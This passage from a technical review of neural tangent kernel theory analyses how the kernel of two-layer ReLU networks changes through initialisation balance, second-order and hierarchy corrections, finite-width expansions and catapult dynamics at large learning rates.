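This holds for any number of examples, even when ReLUs switch on or off during training. In the standard network the constant is about 1 − d, so the hidden weights dominate when the input has many dimensions.

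Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, call an initialisation upstream if the constant is positive, downstream if it is negative and balanced if it is zero. The terms refer to which layer learns faster: large output weights produce large gradients for the hidden weights, which lie further upstream. The direction of a hidden weight vector changes at the rate

s (a_r/‖w_r‖) × [the part of −Σ_k e_k 1{w_r·x_k ≥ 0} x_k perpendicular to w_r]

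so a neuron with a large output weight and a small hidden vector turns quickly.

They solved this exactly for a single linear neuron, f(x) = a w·x, with inputs whose features are uncorrelated and equally scaled. Let β* be the best linear predictor. In the strongly upstream case, a hardly changes while w moves from its small initial value towards β*/a. Once w has moved a distance of a few times its initial length, it points almost exactly along β*, but the output may still be far too small and reaches the right size only later.

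In a linear network, this early turning does not make training rich. The tangent kernel of the single neuron is x·x′ a² + (w·x)(w·x′), and if a² is much larger than ‖w‖², the first term dominates and stays constant however far w turns. In a ReLU network, the corresponding term has the factor 1{w_r·x ≥ 0} 1{w_r·x′ ≥ 0}, which changes as w_r turns. This explains the finding by Kunin and colleagues that linear networks learn features quickly only from a balanced start, while an upstream start can speed up feature learning in ReLU networks.

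They tested this on wide two-layer ReLU networks trained on data from a narrow one. The initial weights were a_r = ±ατ and ‖w_r‖ = τ/α, so α changed the balance between the layers but not the product of their scales. With small τ, neurons from an upstream start clearly lined up with the directions of the data-generating network, while those from a downstream start did not. The combined condition above predicts this, because at small τ the product m τ_a τ_w is too small for the target, and only a large τ_w can keep training lazy. In a sweep with 100-dimensional inputs, small τ with a strongly upstream start gave the lowest test loss. The caption of the figure showing this sweep calls that combination lazy, which contradicts the paper's text and is presumably a mistake.

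Woodworth and colleagues found that the ratio between the layers' weight scales stopped mattering in the rich limit. They trained networks of width 10,000 on scalar inputs, and as they shrank all weights together, the learned function approached the same piecewise linear curve for every ratio they tried. The two results are compatible because shrinking all weights at a fixed ratio sends both s m τ_a τ_w and s m τ_w² to zero, so the network ends up in the rich regime whatever the ratio. At a given small scale, though, the ratio can still decide the regime.

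### Centring the output with paired neurons

Larger scales also increase the spread of the network's random initial output, which has a standard deviation of about 0.7 s√m τ_a τ_w. Training corrects this output on the training inputs but only partly on other inputs, so a lazy network's predictions there retain some of the initial noise.

The usual remedy is to start the neurons in the cancelling pairs described earlier, which make the initial output exactly zero. Pairing doesn't change the kernel on average, because the kernel depends on a_r only through a_r². But the two neurons in a pair contribute identical terms, so the kernel's random fluctuations are as large as in a network with m/2 neurons. Luo and colleagues use pairing for p ≤ 1/2, where the initial output would otherwise not vanish as the width grows. Pairing matters little for the mean-field network, because its initial output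 already shrinks as 1/√m.

Pairing also sets the three-input kernel to zero at the start, since each of its terms is proportional to a_r and the terms from the two neurons in a pair cancel. The smooth part of the kernel's change therefore begins only after training has made the paired neurons' weights differ. Pairing does not suppress activation flips in the same way. With one example and a positive target, the neuron with the negative output weight can switch off while its partner moves further from the activation boundary.

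For their convolutional networks, Chizat and colleagues instead subtracted the initial output and trained f(x) − f_0(x). This leaves the gradients at initialisation unchanged and works for any architecture, but requires keeping a copy of the initial network. The conservation law still involves the uncentred output f, which moves from f_0 to f_0 + y, so the kernel can shrink at first if y and f_0 have opposite signs.

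### Do the hidden layers of a lazy network really stand still?

St-Arnaud argues that a network with the standard scaling can learn features, because the small movements of many activations add up. The paper holds that this feature learning requires a ReLU network with at least two hidden layers, and it accepts an earlier analysis in which the features of a single hidden layer stay fixed.

In the calculation for one training example, the activation of each of the m/2 active neurons in the single hidden layer changes by about |e(0)|/√m, so the activation vector moves a distance of about 0.7|e(0)| at every width. This collective movement allows a lazy network to fit its data. It does not make the kernel move, because it becomes negligible as the width grows compared with the initial vector's length of √(m/2), which is about 71 at width 10,000.

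The same applies to the supporting theorem, which states that the inner product of the activation vectors for two inputs does not stay constant. This inner product is divided by the width m in the kernel but not in St-Arnaud's theorem. In the one-example network started at zero output, the squared length of the activation vector grows by about y², from an initial value of m/2, so the output-weight part of the kernel changes by only about y²/m. Whether this counts as feature learning depends on whether one measures the absolute or the relative change, but only the relative change affects how the network trains.

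In St-Arnaud's experiment, which trained ReLU networks with apparently two hidden layers on a text dataset, the last hidden layer moved by an average distance of 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000. The largest movement of any single neuron also rose, from 0.096 to 0.138. In lazy training, the distance would stay constant as width grows and the movement per neuron would fall. Two widths are too few to tell whether the wider network had left the lazy regime or had trained further.

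## Second-order and higher corrections to the fixed-kernel picture

The linearised network stops at the first-order term of the Taylor expansion in the weights, so its kernel never changes. Adding the second-order term lets the kernel change. For a two-layer ReLU network, this term has a short explicit formula, and the expansion ends there as long as no neuron switches on or off.

### The second derivatives of the network

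Between flips, as noted earlier, the only nonzero second derivatives of the output couple a neuron's output weight with its own hidden weights:

∂²f/∂a_r∂w_r = (1/√m) 1{w_r·x ≥ 0} x

The Hessian H, the matrix of all second derivatives, has one block per neuron. For an input of length 1, the block of an active neuron has two nonzero eigenvalues, 1/√m and −1/√m, so the operator norm of H is 1/√m. The total curvature does not shrink with width, because about m/2 neurons are active and the squared eigenvalues therefore add up to about 1. A wider network spreads this curvature over more directions.

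Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, attribute the nearly constant kernel to the small norm of H. A model has a constant kernel exactly when it is linear in its weights. If the norm of H stays below ε within a distance R of the starting weights, no kernel entry changes by more than order εR. They reject the common explanation that the kernel stays fixed because the weights hardly move. Each weight moves by about 1/√m, but the weight vector moves a Euclidean distance of at least |f(x) − y| divided by the largest gradient norm along the way. In the one-example network with λ = 1, this lower bound is about |e(0)|, and the weight vector moves about that far at every width.

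Small weight changes do not guarantee a constant kernel when the output layer is nonlinear. Suppose the model is φ(f(x)), where f is a wide network with tangent kernel K and φ is a smooth nonlinear function. The model's kernel at x is φ′(f)² K(x, x), which changes as soon as f does, by an amount that does not depend on the width. Liu and colleagues constructed wide networks of this kind that gradient descent provably fits even though their kernels change substantially, so a constant kernel is not necessary for successful training.

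For the two-layer ReLU network, the bound εR is of order 1/√m, but the smooth change in the kernel is of order 1/m because of the direction in which the gradient changes. If the weights move a distance |y| along the gradient, the gradient changes by a vector of length about |y|/√m, as the bound allows. But H maps each layer's part of the gradient to the other layer. The gradient's component for a_r is proportional to the neuron's activation, while the change in that component is proportional to a_r. The inner product of the gradient with H times the gradient is 2f(x)/m, which is of order 1/m because the random signs keep f(x) of order 1. The gradient's length therefore hardly changes, and neither does K(x, x), which is the square of that length.

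### The quadratic model

Adding the second-order term to the linearised network gives the quadratic model:

f_quad(x) = f_lin(x) + (1/√m) Σ_r Δa_r 1{w_r(0)·x ≥ 0} Δw_r·x

Zhu and colleagues derived this expression. The constant, linear and quadratic terms combine into (1/√m) Σ_r a_r 1{w_r(0)·x ≥ 0} w_r·x, which is the original network with its activation pattern frozen at initialization. The quadratic model therefore matches the network exactly until a neuron's activation first flips on a training input.

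Its kernel is

K_quad(x, x′) = (1/m) Σ_r 1{w_r(0)·x ≥ 0} 1{w_r(0)·x′ ≥ 0} [ a_r² x·x′ + (w_r·x)(w_r·x′) ]

This is the network's kernel with frozen patterns, and under gradient flow its rate of change comes from the three-input kernel K3 derived earlier. A finite gradient step adds a term in η². For one training example, the new values after a step are

e_new = e (1 − ηλ + η² e f/m)

λ_new = λ − 4η e f/m + η² e² λ/m

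If η is below 2/λ, the residual shrinks geometrically while each step changes λ by order 1/m, so the total change in λ is also of order 1/m. At larger learning rates the η² terms can dominate, as the next section discusses.

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) presents the quadratic model as a minimal model of representation learning, because a linear model has fixed features and the second-order term is the smallest addition that lets them change. The book's counterpart to K3 is the differential of the neural tangent kernel, a product of one second derivative and two gradients. It drives the kernel's leading-order change, much as the kernel drives the change in the outputs.

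The quadratic model is exact until the first neuron flips, which happens sooner in a wider network. In the one-example network, about 0.2m neurons per unit of activation lie just above the boundary and have the sign that moves them toward it. The closest of these starts about 5/m away and moves at speed |e|/√m, so the first flip comes at t ≈ 5/(√m |e|). For |e| = 1 that is t = 0.5 at width 100 and t = 0.05 at width 10,000. More neurons flip in the wider network, but each flip has a smaller effect.

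If only the hidden weights are trained, Δa_r is always zero and the quadratic model reduces to the linearised network. Higher-order terms do not help. The derivatives at the starting weights do not contain the ReLU's jump in slope at zero, so no Taylor expansion around those weights includes the activation flips.

### The neural tangent hierarchy

With a smooth activation, the expansion does not stop at second order. Huang and Yau used the endless chain of equations that begins with the kernel and K3, the neural tangent hierarchy, to bound how far the kernel moves. Write K_q for the kernel with q inputs, so that K_2 is the neural tangent kernel. Then

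de_i/dt = −Σ_k K_2(i, k) e_k

dK_q(i_1, …, i_q)/dt = −Σ_k K_{q+1}(i_1, …, i_q, k) e_k

They proved that, up to logarithmic factors, K_q is at most of order m^(1−q/2) for a period that grows with the width. Every two additional inputs reduce this bound by a factor of m. At the start of training, kernels with odd q are even smaller, at most of order m^((1−q)/2). In a two-layer network, this is because every term of these kernels contains an odd power of a_r, so the random signs cancel.

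K3 starts at order 1/m. Its rate of change is K4 weighted by the residual, and K4 is also of order 1/m, so K3 is at most of order (1 + t)/m at time t. For a fixed number of examples, the neural tangent kernel therefore changes at a rate of at most order (1 + t)/m, up to logarithms. Huang and Yau average the loss over the n examples, so their t is n times the t used here.

For one example and fixed activation patterns, the hierarchy can be written out completely. K3 is 4f/m, as before. Differentiating it gives K4 = 4λ/m, and further differentiation gives K5 = 16f/m² and K6 = 16λ/m². Each kernel is 4/m times the one two orders below it. All the kernels therefore depend on only two changing quantities, f and λ, which is why two equations were enough to solve this case. In general, the hierarchy does not close, and one has to truncate it.

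### Truncating the hierarchy

Huang and Yau cut the hierarchy at level p by holding K_p at its initial value. With p = 2, the neural tangent kernel is fixed, and the outputs follow the linearised network. With p = 3, K_3 is fixed and the kernel can change. If the neurons start in cancelling pairs, K_3 starts at zero, so the kernel stays fixed as it does with p = 2. With p = 4, K_3 can grow from zero, and the kernel changes in response to the targets.

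For even p, the distance between the true residual and the truncated one is at most of order

(1 + t) t^(p−1) √n / m^(p/2) × min(t, n/λ)

where t is in their units and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix. The error thus gets an additional factor of 1/m for every two levels, at the price of a factor of t². It stays small only for a limited time. Up to constants and logarithms, the theorem requires t to be below both √(λm/n) and m^(p/(2(p+1))). The second limit is m^(1/3) for p = 2 and m^(2/5) for p = 4, and it approaches √m as p grows. Adding levels therefore increases the accuracy within the time window but cannot extend the window beyond about √m.

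The second limit comes from a bound on the largest entry of the vectors that make up the kernels. Huang and Yau showed that the (p+1)-th time derivative of this largest entry is at most the entry's 2p-th power divided by m^(p/2). The largest entry starts at logarithmic size, so it cannot grow much before t^(p+1) reaches m^(p/2).

Fitting the data takes a time of about (n/λ) log(n/ε), where ε is the target error. This is within the first limit if m is larger than about (n/λ)³, up to logarithms. Huang and Yau proved exponential convergence for smooth activations at the same width. Treating λ as a constant, they also found that the truncation at p = 2 describes training to the end if m is much larger than n^(7/2), and the truncation at p = 3 does so if m is much larger than n³. The p = 3 condition goes slightly beyond their theorem, which assumes an even p.

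The hierarchy is more useful for proofs than for computation. For 128 training examples, K3 has about 2 million entries and K4 about 270 million, not counting test inputs. Huang and Yau also assume that groups of up to 2p + 1 training inputs are linearly independent, so the input dimension must be at least 2p + 1.

### From a smooth activation to the ReLU

Each step up the hierarchy differentiates the activation once more, and the theorems assume bounds on its first 2p + 1 derivatives. The ReLU has no second derivative at zero, and a truncated hierarchy that ignores the kink there leaves out the effect of neurons switching between active and inactive on a training input.

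The softplus ln(1 + exp(βz))/β is a smooth approximation to the ReLU that becomes sharper as β grows. Its slope rises from 0 to 1 over a range of about 1/β around zero, and its second derivative is at most β/4. When only the hidden weights train, the Hessian of the network's output has blocks (1/√m) a_r σ″(w_r·x) x xᵀ. The bound that Liu and colleagues prove for such networks then gives a norm of at most β/(4√m). This bound goes to zero as the width m grows with β fixed, but it stays at 1/4 if β = √m.

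The kernel changes less than this norm suggests. The direct estimate below is for one example and is not a published result. If only the hidden weights train and β is much larger than 1, the kernel is λ = (1/m) Σ_r σ′(s_r)², where s_r = w_r·x, and it starts near 1/2. A neuron with slope 1 moves a distance u = 2|e(0)|/√m during training, up or down depending on the sign of a_r.

The first-order change in λ contains the random signs a_r. They mostly cancel and leave a random change of about 0.4√β |e(0)|/m, which can be positive or negative. In the second-order change the signs appear squared, so nothing cancels. Only neurons near zero contribute, and the density of s_r there is 0.4, so this part is

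Δλ ≈ −0.4 u² ∫ σ′(z)² σ″(z)² dz = −0.4 u² · β/20 = −0.08 β e(0)²/m

The squared second derivatives contribute a term of order β/m, which always lowers the kernel. For |e(0)| = 1, this term exceeds the random part when β is above roughly 25.

This estimate applies only if u is small compared with 1/β, the range over which the slope rises. If u is much larger, a neuron near zero crosses the whole range and effectively flips, so the change is the flip result, −0.4|e(0)|/√m, regardless of β. The two expressions are equal at β = 5√m/|e(0)|, and both overestimate the change near this point. The β/m term therefore levels off at order 1/√m once β is of order √m.

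At m = 10,000 and |e(0)| = 1, the second-order term lowers λ by 0.00008 for a softplus network with β = 10 and by 0.0004 for one with β = 50. For the ReLU network, the decrease is 0.004. At a fixed β, the change falls as 1/m once the network is wide enough. If β goes to infinity before m does, the change falls as 1/√m. A softplus network can compute nearly the same function as a ReLU network at the start of training and still have a kernel that changes at a different rate.

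### The leading correction in 1/m

Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, calculated the leading correction explicitly. They first found a rule that bounds averages over random initialisations. In a product of outputs and derivatives of outputs, two factors belong to the same cluster if they share a derivative index that is summed over all weights. The average of the product is then at most of order m^s, where s = e + (o − k)/2, e is the number of even-sized clusters, o is the number of odd-sized clusters, and k is the number of factors.

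The kernel is a product of two gradients in one cluster, so s = 1 − 1 = 0 and its size does not depend on the width. The kernel's average rate of change at the start of training has four factors, with a second derivative and two gradients in one cluster and the output f in another. Both clusters are odd, so s = 1 − 2 = −1. The rule is a conjecture in general, but Dyer and Gur-Ari proved it for deep linear networks, for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, and for ReLU networks when all the inputs are equal.

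Applied to K5 and beyond, the rule gives averages of order 1/m² in the kernel's evolution. To order 1/m, one therefore needs only K3 and K4 at their initial values, with the residual of the fixed-kernel solution, e(t) = exp(−K(0)t) e(0). Let E_k(t) be the integral of e_k from 0 to t, and let F_kl(t) be the integral of e_k E_l over the same period. Then

K_ij(t) ≈ K_ij(0) − Σ_k K3(i,j,k) E_k(t) + Σ_k Σ_l K4(i,j,k,l) F_kl(t)

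Inserting this change into the residual equation gives the correction to the outputs.

For one example with fixed activation patterns, K3 = 4f/m and K4 = 4λ/m. The formula gives a total change in λ of 2(y² − f(0)²)/(mλ(0)), which is the first term in the expansion of the conservation law. The table compares this result with the other approximations for a network that starts at f = 0 and λ = 1. All values are calculated directly, and the last column uses the earlier flip estimates.

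| Width | Target | Fixed kernel | 1/m formula | Hierarchy with p = 4 | Quadratic model | Network with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.08 | 2.24 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.0002 | 1.0002 | 1.0002 | 0.998 |

In the first row, the correction is as large as the kernel. The 1/m formula is far off because it uses the residual of the fixed-kernel solution, which decays too slowly. The truncated hierarchy uses the same initial K3 and K4 but updates the residual as the kernel grows, and comes much closer. In the last row, the three approximations agree, but they predict an increase where the network's kernel decreases. At that width, the fixed kernel is slightly more accurate than any of its smooth corrections.

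Flips also limit an argument by Dyer and Gur-Ari, who extended results from the start of training to later times by assuming that the kernel is an analytic function of time. Its derivatives at t = 0 would then determine its later values. For a ReLU network they don't, because the derivatives at t = 0 leave out the effect of flips.

Their numerical tests of the rule do not settle this point, because the tests used derivatives at initialisation. In networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, the average that governs the kernel's first change scaled as m^(−1.03) for the ReLU and m^(−1.01) for tanh. Another average, which contains a third derivative of the output, scaled as m^(−0.98) for tanh but as m^(−2.01) for the ReLU. In the two-layer ReLU network this average is exactly zero, because the third derivatives are zero away from the kink. *On the asymptotics of wide networks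 with polynomial activations* (2020) also mentions occasional differences in scaling between piecewise-linear and analytic activations.

In a separate experiment, Dyer and Gur-Ari trained the networks on two classes of MNIST digits with 1,000 images each, taking 1,024 steps at a learning rate of 1 and averaging over 100 initialisations. For several activation functions, the deviation of a randomly chosen kernel entry from its initial value fell as 1/m. This does not rule out a 1/√m contribution from flips in ReLU networks because, by the rough estimate for nearly perpendicular inputs, flips would cause most of the change with 2,000 examples only at widths above about 36 million. Digits are far from perpendicular, so this number is only indicative.

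### Averages over initialisations

For one hidden layer, which is depth 2 in Hanin and Nica's count of weight layers, the sum over pairs of layers in their result on the first gradient step has a single term. The average change in K(x, x) is then 1/m times a factor that depends on the input. They state this change only up to universal constants and as a positive quantity, but the definition in their proof has a minus sign, so the average change is a decrease. This agrees with the rate of −2/m found earlier for the network in this report.

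Hanin and Nica left open what happens with batches of more than one example. For the two-layer network, one can work this out by averaging the products f(x_k) K3(i,i,k). An example perpendicular to x_i contributes −1/(2m) to the average initial rate of change of K(x_i, x_i), and x_i itself contributes −2/m. With n nearly perpendicular examples, the total is about −(n + 3)/(2m), whatever the targets, so the decrease does not average out over a larger batch. It reverses later, when the outputs have grown towards their targets. This calculation, like their proof, ignores ReLU activation flips.

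Their bounds on the kernel's second moment are also too loose to show how much a wide two-layer network's kernel varies between initialisations, because the variance is small and the bounds hold only up to universal constants. By direct calculation, the relative variance of K(x, x) is 2/m for output weights of ±1 and 3/m for normally distributed ones.

The rule of Dyer and Gur-Ari gives powers of m but no coefficients. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* shows how to calculate the coefficients. Each diagram stands for one term of an average, and a set of rules translates it into Gaussian integrals over the layer below. Summing all the diagrams of a given order produces a recursion from one layer to the next for the average kernel and for the quantities that determine how it changes in training.

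With one hidden layer, the mean of the initial kernel equals the limiting kernel at every width and for every pair of inputs. In deeper ReLU networks, this still holds for K(x, x) but not for K(x, x′) with two different inputs. For one input, the average squared activation of a ReLU neuron is proportional to the squared length of the activation vector in the layer below, so random fluctuations in that length average out. For two inputs, the average product of the activations also depends nonlinearly on the angle between their activation vectors in the layer below, so fluctuations in that angle shift the mean. The result for K(x, x) holds for any activation that satisfies σ(cz) = cσ(z) for positive c.

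Experiments with sampled ReLU networks confirmed both parts. The single-input average matched its infinite-width value at finite widths, while the two-input average approached it only as the width grew. For GeLU, which does not have this scaling property, the first-order formula agreed closely with sampled kernels at the fourth layer from a width of about 20. That is very small for an expansion in 1/m, but the test concerns kernels at initialisation, so it does not show that a similar expansion would describe how the kernel of a ReLU network of width 20 changes during training.

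### Training on the second-order term

In all these results the second-order term is a small correction to the first-order one. Bai and Lee (2019), in *Beyond Linearization*, asked whether the second-order term could instead do most of the work. They trained only the hidden weights of a two-layer network, with the factor 1/√m and neurons in cancelling pairs. Its activation has a second derivative that changes at a bounded rate. The cube of the ReLU qualifies, but the ReLU itself does not. The second-order term is then

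f_Q(x) = (1/(2√m)) Σ_r a_r σ″(w_r(0)·x) (Δw_r·x)²

In ordinary training each neuron moves by about 1/√m, which makes the first-order term of order 1 and f_Q of order 1/√m. Bai and Lee let each neuron move by about m^(−1/4) instead. This larger movement would make the first-order term far too large, so they multiply each Δw_r by an independent random sign, which cancels most of that term and leaves it of order m^(−1/4). The signs don't affect f_Q, which contains Δw_r squared and is now of order 1. At a width of 10,000, each neuron moves by about 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the first-order term is about a tenth the size of f_Q, ignoring constants.

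Plain gradient descent on the original loss does not find such weights, because it follows the first-order term. The method instead minimises the loss averaged over the random signs, drawing new signs at every step, plus a penalty that keeps the movements near m^(−1/4). The loss is no longer convex, but Bai and Lee proved that if the network is wide enough, any point with zero gradient and no direction of negative curvature has a loss close to that of the best quadratic model. Gradient descent with added noise can find such points.

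The benefit is that fewer training examples are needed. Suppose that the label is the product of two of the d input coordinates, which are all ±1. On a noisy version of this task, the linearised network needs at least order d² examples, by an earlier lower bound, while the randomised network needs only order d. For a polynomial of degree p in a single direction, the randomised network needs about p/d times as many examples as the linearised one. This second result is weaker because it compares two upper bounds, and the linearised network may need fewer examples than its bound suggests. Both results assume that the inputs are spread fairly evenly over all directions and that the loss has a bounded slope, which is true of the logistic loss but not the squared loss.

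For the ReLU, σ″ is zero away from the activation boundary, so f_Q vanishes when only the hidden weights train. A rough count suggests that neurons crossing their boundaries would take its place. If each neuron moves by about m^(−1/4), about m^(3/4) neurons cross their boundaries on a given input, and each changes the output by up to about m^(−3/4) beyond its first-order effect. This change has the sign of a_r whichever way the neuron moves, so random directions of movement do not cancel it. If neurons with positive output weights move further than those with negative ones, the total can be of order 1, as large as f_Q is for a smooth activation. Bai and Lee's guarantee does not carry over, because they assume that σ″ changes at a bounded rate.

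## Large learning rates

The theorems and corrections so far assume small steps. At a larger learning rate, gradient descent can change the kernel by an amount comparable to the kernel's size, even in a very wide network with the standard scaling, where gradient flow would leave it almost unchanged.

### Why a fixed kernel diverges above 2/λ_max

Under a fixed kernel, each step multiplies the residual's component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. When ηλ > 2, the component changes sign at every step and grows without limit. As η increases, the largest eigenvalue λ_max crosses this threshold first, so the loss diverges once η exceeds 2/λ_max.

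For two inputs at 60 degrees, the limiting kernel has eigenvalues 1.471 and 0.529, and the learning-rate threshold is 1.36. At η = 1.5, the difference between the two residuals shrinks to a fifth at every step. Their sum grows by a factor of 1.21 per step, or more than 10,000-fold over 50 steps.

A linearised network cannot move to a flatter solution when the learning rate is too large, because its gradients are the same at all weights and so every solution has the same kernel. A real network can fit the same data with different kernels. For example, a single active neuron with output weight a and activation s has output a·s and kernel a² + s². The pairs (a, s) = (4, ¼) and (1, 1) both give an output of 1, but their kernels are 16.06 and 2. *Product-Stability* (2026) studies gradient descent on this one-neuron model for a general loss and proves convergence in cases where the steps are too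 large for the nearest solution. Gradient descent moves away from a nearby solution that is slightly too sharp for its learning rate, but it can still converge because flatter solutions with the same output exist.

### The discrete equations for one example

The previous section stated the quadratic model's exact update for one training example, which Zhu and colleagues derived. The derivation is short. Suppose that no neuron flips, and write s_r for the activation of neuron r. A step with residual e changes each active neuron by

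a_r → a_r − (ηe/√m) s_r

s_r → s_r − (ηe/√m) a_r

The new output is 1/√m times the sum of the products of these new values. Multiplying out gives the old output f, minus ηe times the kernel λ, plus a term in η². The new kernel is 1/m times the sum of the new squares. With a prime for the value after the step,

e′ = e (1 − ηλ + η²ef/m)

λ′ = λ − 4ηef/m + η²e²λ/m

If the target is 0, then e = f, and two combinations describe everything: u = η²e²/m, which is proportional to the loss, and v = ηλ. The equations become

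u′ = (1 − v + u)² u

v′ = v − u(4 − v)

The kernel falls because of the term −4u. This term comes from −4ηef/m, which is minus the product of the three-input kernel 4f/m, the residual e and the learning rate η. Under gradient flow it has little effect in a wide network, because the output soon reaches zero. A step that is too large moves the output past zero to a value of opposite sign and larger magnitude. The residual changes sign too, so its product with the output stays positive and the next step lowers the kernel again. The term +uv, which is second order in the learning rate, raises the kernel, but it is smaller than 4u as long as v is below 4.

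The conservation law for gradient flow shows the same thing in another way. By direct calculation, a finite step multiplies a_r + s_r by 1 − ηe/√m and a_r − s_r by 1 + ηe/√m. The quantity λ² − 4f²/m, which gradient flow keeps constant, is therefore multiplied by

(1 − η²e²/m)²

at every step, whatever the target. This factor is practically 1 while the residual is of order 1 and the network is wide. It departs from 1 when the residual becomes comparable to √m/η.

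### A catapult, step by step

The table shows how u and v evolve under the equations, starting from u = 0.01 and v = 3. These starting values correspond to a network of width 100 with λ = 1, an initial output of one third, and a learning rate of 3, at which training would diverge if the kernel stayed fixed.

| Step | u | v = ηλ | Loss relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 3.00 | 1 |
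| 1 | 0.040 | 2.99 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.151 | 2.95 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 2.79 | 49 |
| 4 | 0.829 | 2.20 | 83 |
| 5 | 0.115 | 0.71 | 12 |
| 6 | 0.019 | 0.33 | 1.9 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The kernel hardly changes in the first two steps, and the loss roughly quadruples at each, as it would with a fixed kernel. By step 4 the loss is 83 times its initial value, and u is large enough to remove most of the kernel in one step. The loss then falls sharply. The kernel ends at about 6 per cent of its starting value, far below the limit of 2/3 for stability at this learning rate.

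Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) discovered this behaviour and named it the catapult effect in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*. They derived the same pair of equations for a network with one hidden layer and no activation function, trained on one example with target 0. The equations are exact for that network, with no Taylor expansion. They interpret the decrease in the kernel as the layers aligning. At a given output, the kernel is smallest when the vector of output weights and the vector of activations are equal in length and parallel (or opposite), and the catapult shrinks the parts of the two vectors that are perpendicular to each other.

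### Three ranges of the learning rate

Zhu and colleagues proved that the quadratic model of the two-layer ReLU network behaves in one of three ways when trained on a single example, depending on the learning rate η and the initial kernel λ(0). This holds with high probability over the initialisation, except in gaps of relative width of order log(m)/√m around the boundaries between the three cases.

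- Below 2/λ(0), the loss falls at every step. The kernel changes by at most order 1/(mδ), where δ is the smaller of ηλ(0) and 2 − ηλ(0), so the bound gets worse close to the threshold.
- Between 2/λ(0) and 4/λ(0), the loss first rises to at least order m(ηλ(0) − 2)²/log m and then falls back to order 1.
- Above 4/λ(0), the term +uv is larger than 4u. The kernel grows together with the loss, and training diverges.

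They also showed that the only stable end points of the equations have zero loss and a kernel below 2/η.

Their theorem for several examples covers only one-dimensional inputs. The kernel matrix then has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, λ₁ for the inputs of one sign and a smaller λ₂ for the inputs of the other. If η lies between 2/λ₁ and 2/λ₂, the loss catapults only along the first eigenvector. If η lies between 2/λ₂ and 4/λ₁, it catapults along both. In their simulation, 2/λ₁ was 0.37 and 2/λ₂ was 0.39. Both eigenvalues stayed nearly constant when η was below 0.37, only λ₁ fell when η was between the two values, and both fell when η was above 0.39. For inputs in many dimensions, they observed catapults in the top eigenvectors experimentally but did not prove that they occur.

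### Why width does not remove the catapult

The range between 2/λ(0) and 4/λ(0) does not disappear as the width grows, even though a wide network is nearly linear in its weights. The equations for u and v do not contain m, so the width affects only the starting point, where u is of order 1/m if the output is of order 1. If v is above 2, u grows however small it is at the start.

The number of steps needed therefore grows only logarithmically with width. With v = 3 the loss roughly quadruples at each step, so a hundred times the width adds about log₄(100) = 3.3 steps. Iterating the equations from u = 0.0001, which corresponds to width 10,000 with the same initial output, puts the peak at step 7 instead of step 4. At the peak, u is 0.79, almost as before, so the loss reaches about 440, compared with 4.6 at width 100. In these two runs the peak loss is close to proportional to the width, which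 suggests that the logarithm in the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues comes from their method of proof.

The weights must also move further than in an ordinary fit, which would need a distance of about 1/3 from the same start. The squared length of the vector of all active output weights and activations is mλ. To bring λ from 1 to 2/3, the length of this vector must shrink from √m to 0.82√m, so the vector must move at least 0.18√m. That is 18 at width 10,000, and the largest single step in the run above is about 81 long. Zhu and colleagues reach the same conclusion by contradiction. Inside a ball whose radius does not depend on the width, a wide enough network follows its linearisation, which diverges, so a network that converges must have left the ball.

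This is also why the expansion in 1/m from the previous section fails here. For a fixed number of steps, the infinite-width limit is a linear model that diverges. Lewkowycz and colleagues obtain the catapult in the limit by letting the number of steps grow with the logarithm of the width. The output then reaches order √m, all terms of the expansion are equally large, and no finite number of them describes the result. Afterwards the output returns to order 1 and the kernel stops changing. Lewkowycz and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on 512 MNIST digits and linearised it after ten steps. For learning rates up to about 4/λ(0), the linearised network reached the same accuracy as the original.

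### Measurements, and the wider range for ReLU

Lewkowycz and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on squared loss by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random batch of examples. The lower threshold matched the theoretical value of 2/λ(0), where λ is now the largest kernel eigenvalue. At learning rates below it, the kernel stayed constant early in training. Above it, the loss rose for fewer than ten steps and λ dropped below 2/η.

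The upper limit on the learning rate was about 12/λ(0) for ReLU networks of quite different architectures, but near 4/λ(0) for a tanh network. The paper suggested that ReLU networks might have a separate mechanism for reducing curvature, but did not identify one.

The one-hidden-layer network on 512 digits had its best test accuracy at a learning rate above the 2/λ(0) threshold and close to 12/λ(0). It is less clear that the catapult is the reason. When learning rates were compared at equal total training time (η times the number of steps), a residual network still did best above the threshold, but a convolutional network did equally well at every learning rate up to the maximum. Zhu and colleagues compared networks with their linear and quadratic models on three image datasets, one speech dataset and one text dataset. Below the threshold, all three models had nearly the same test loss. Above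 it, the linear model diverged, while the network and the quadratic model both reached a lower test loss than they had below it.

### What activation flips add

The quadratic model keeps the activation pattern fixed. This is a fair approximation when each neuron moves by 1/√m, but in a catapult each neuron moves by an amount of order 1. Meltzer and Liu (2023) estimate in *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets* that once the output reaches order √m, a fixed fraction of all activations changes sign, regardless of the network's width.

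They also proved a result for the two-layer ReLU network itself, flips included, with one example of dimension one. Let N be the sum of a_r² + s_r² over the neurons that are active at the start, where s_r is the value of w_r·x even if it later becomes negative. Because scaling all weights by c scales the output by c², the inner product of the weights with the output's gradient is 2f, and for target 0 one step gives

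N′ = N − ηf²(4 − ηλ)

The kernel λ equals N/m at the start and is at most N/m afterwards, because a neuron that switches off drops out of λ but stays in N. If η is below 4/λ(0), then N falls at the first step, which keeps ηλ below 4 at the next step, and the same argument applies to every later step. Summing the decreases in N shows that the sum of f² over all steps is at most N(0)/(η(4 − ηλ(0))), so the output goes to zero.

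The argument is less complete for a positive target. Meltzer and Liu show that N falls by an amount of order m in every catapult, so the kernel should become stable again after a finite number of catapults. This does not rule out every neuron switching off. A network with every neuron off fits its one example perfectly if the target is 0, but it can no longer learn any other target.

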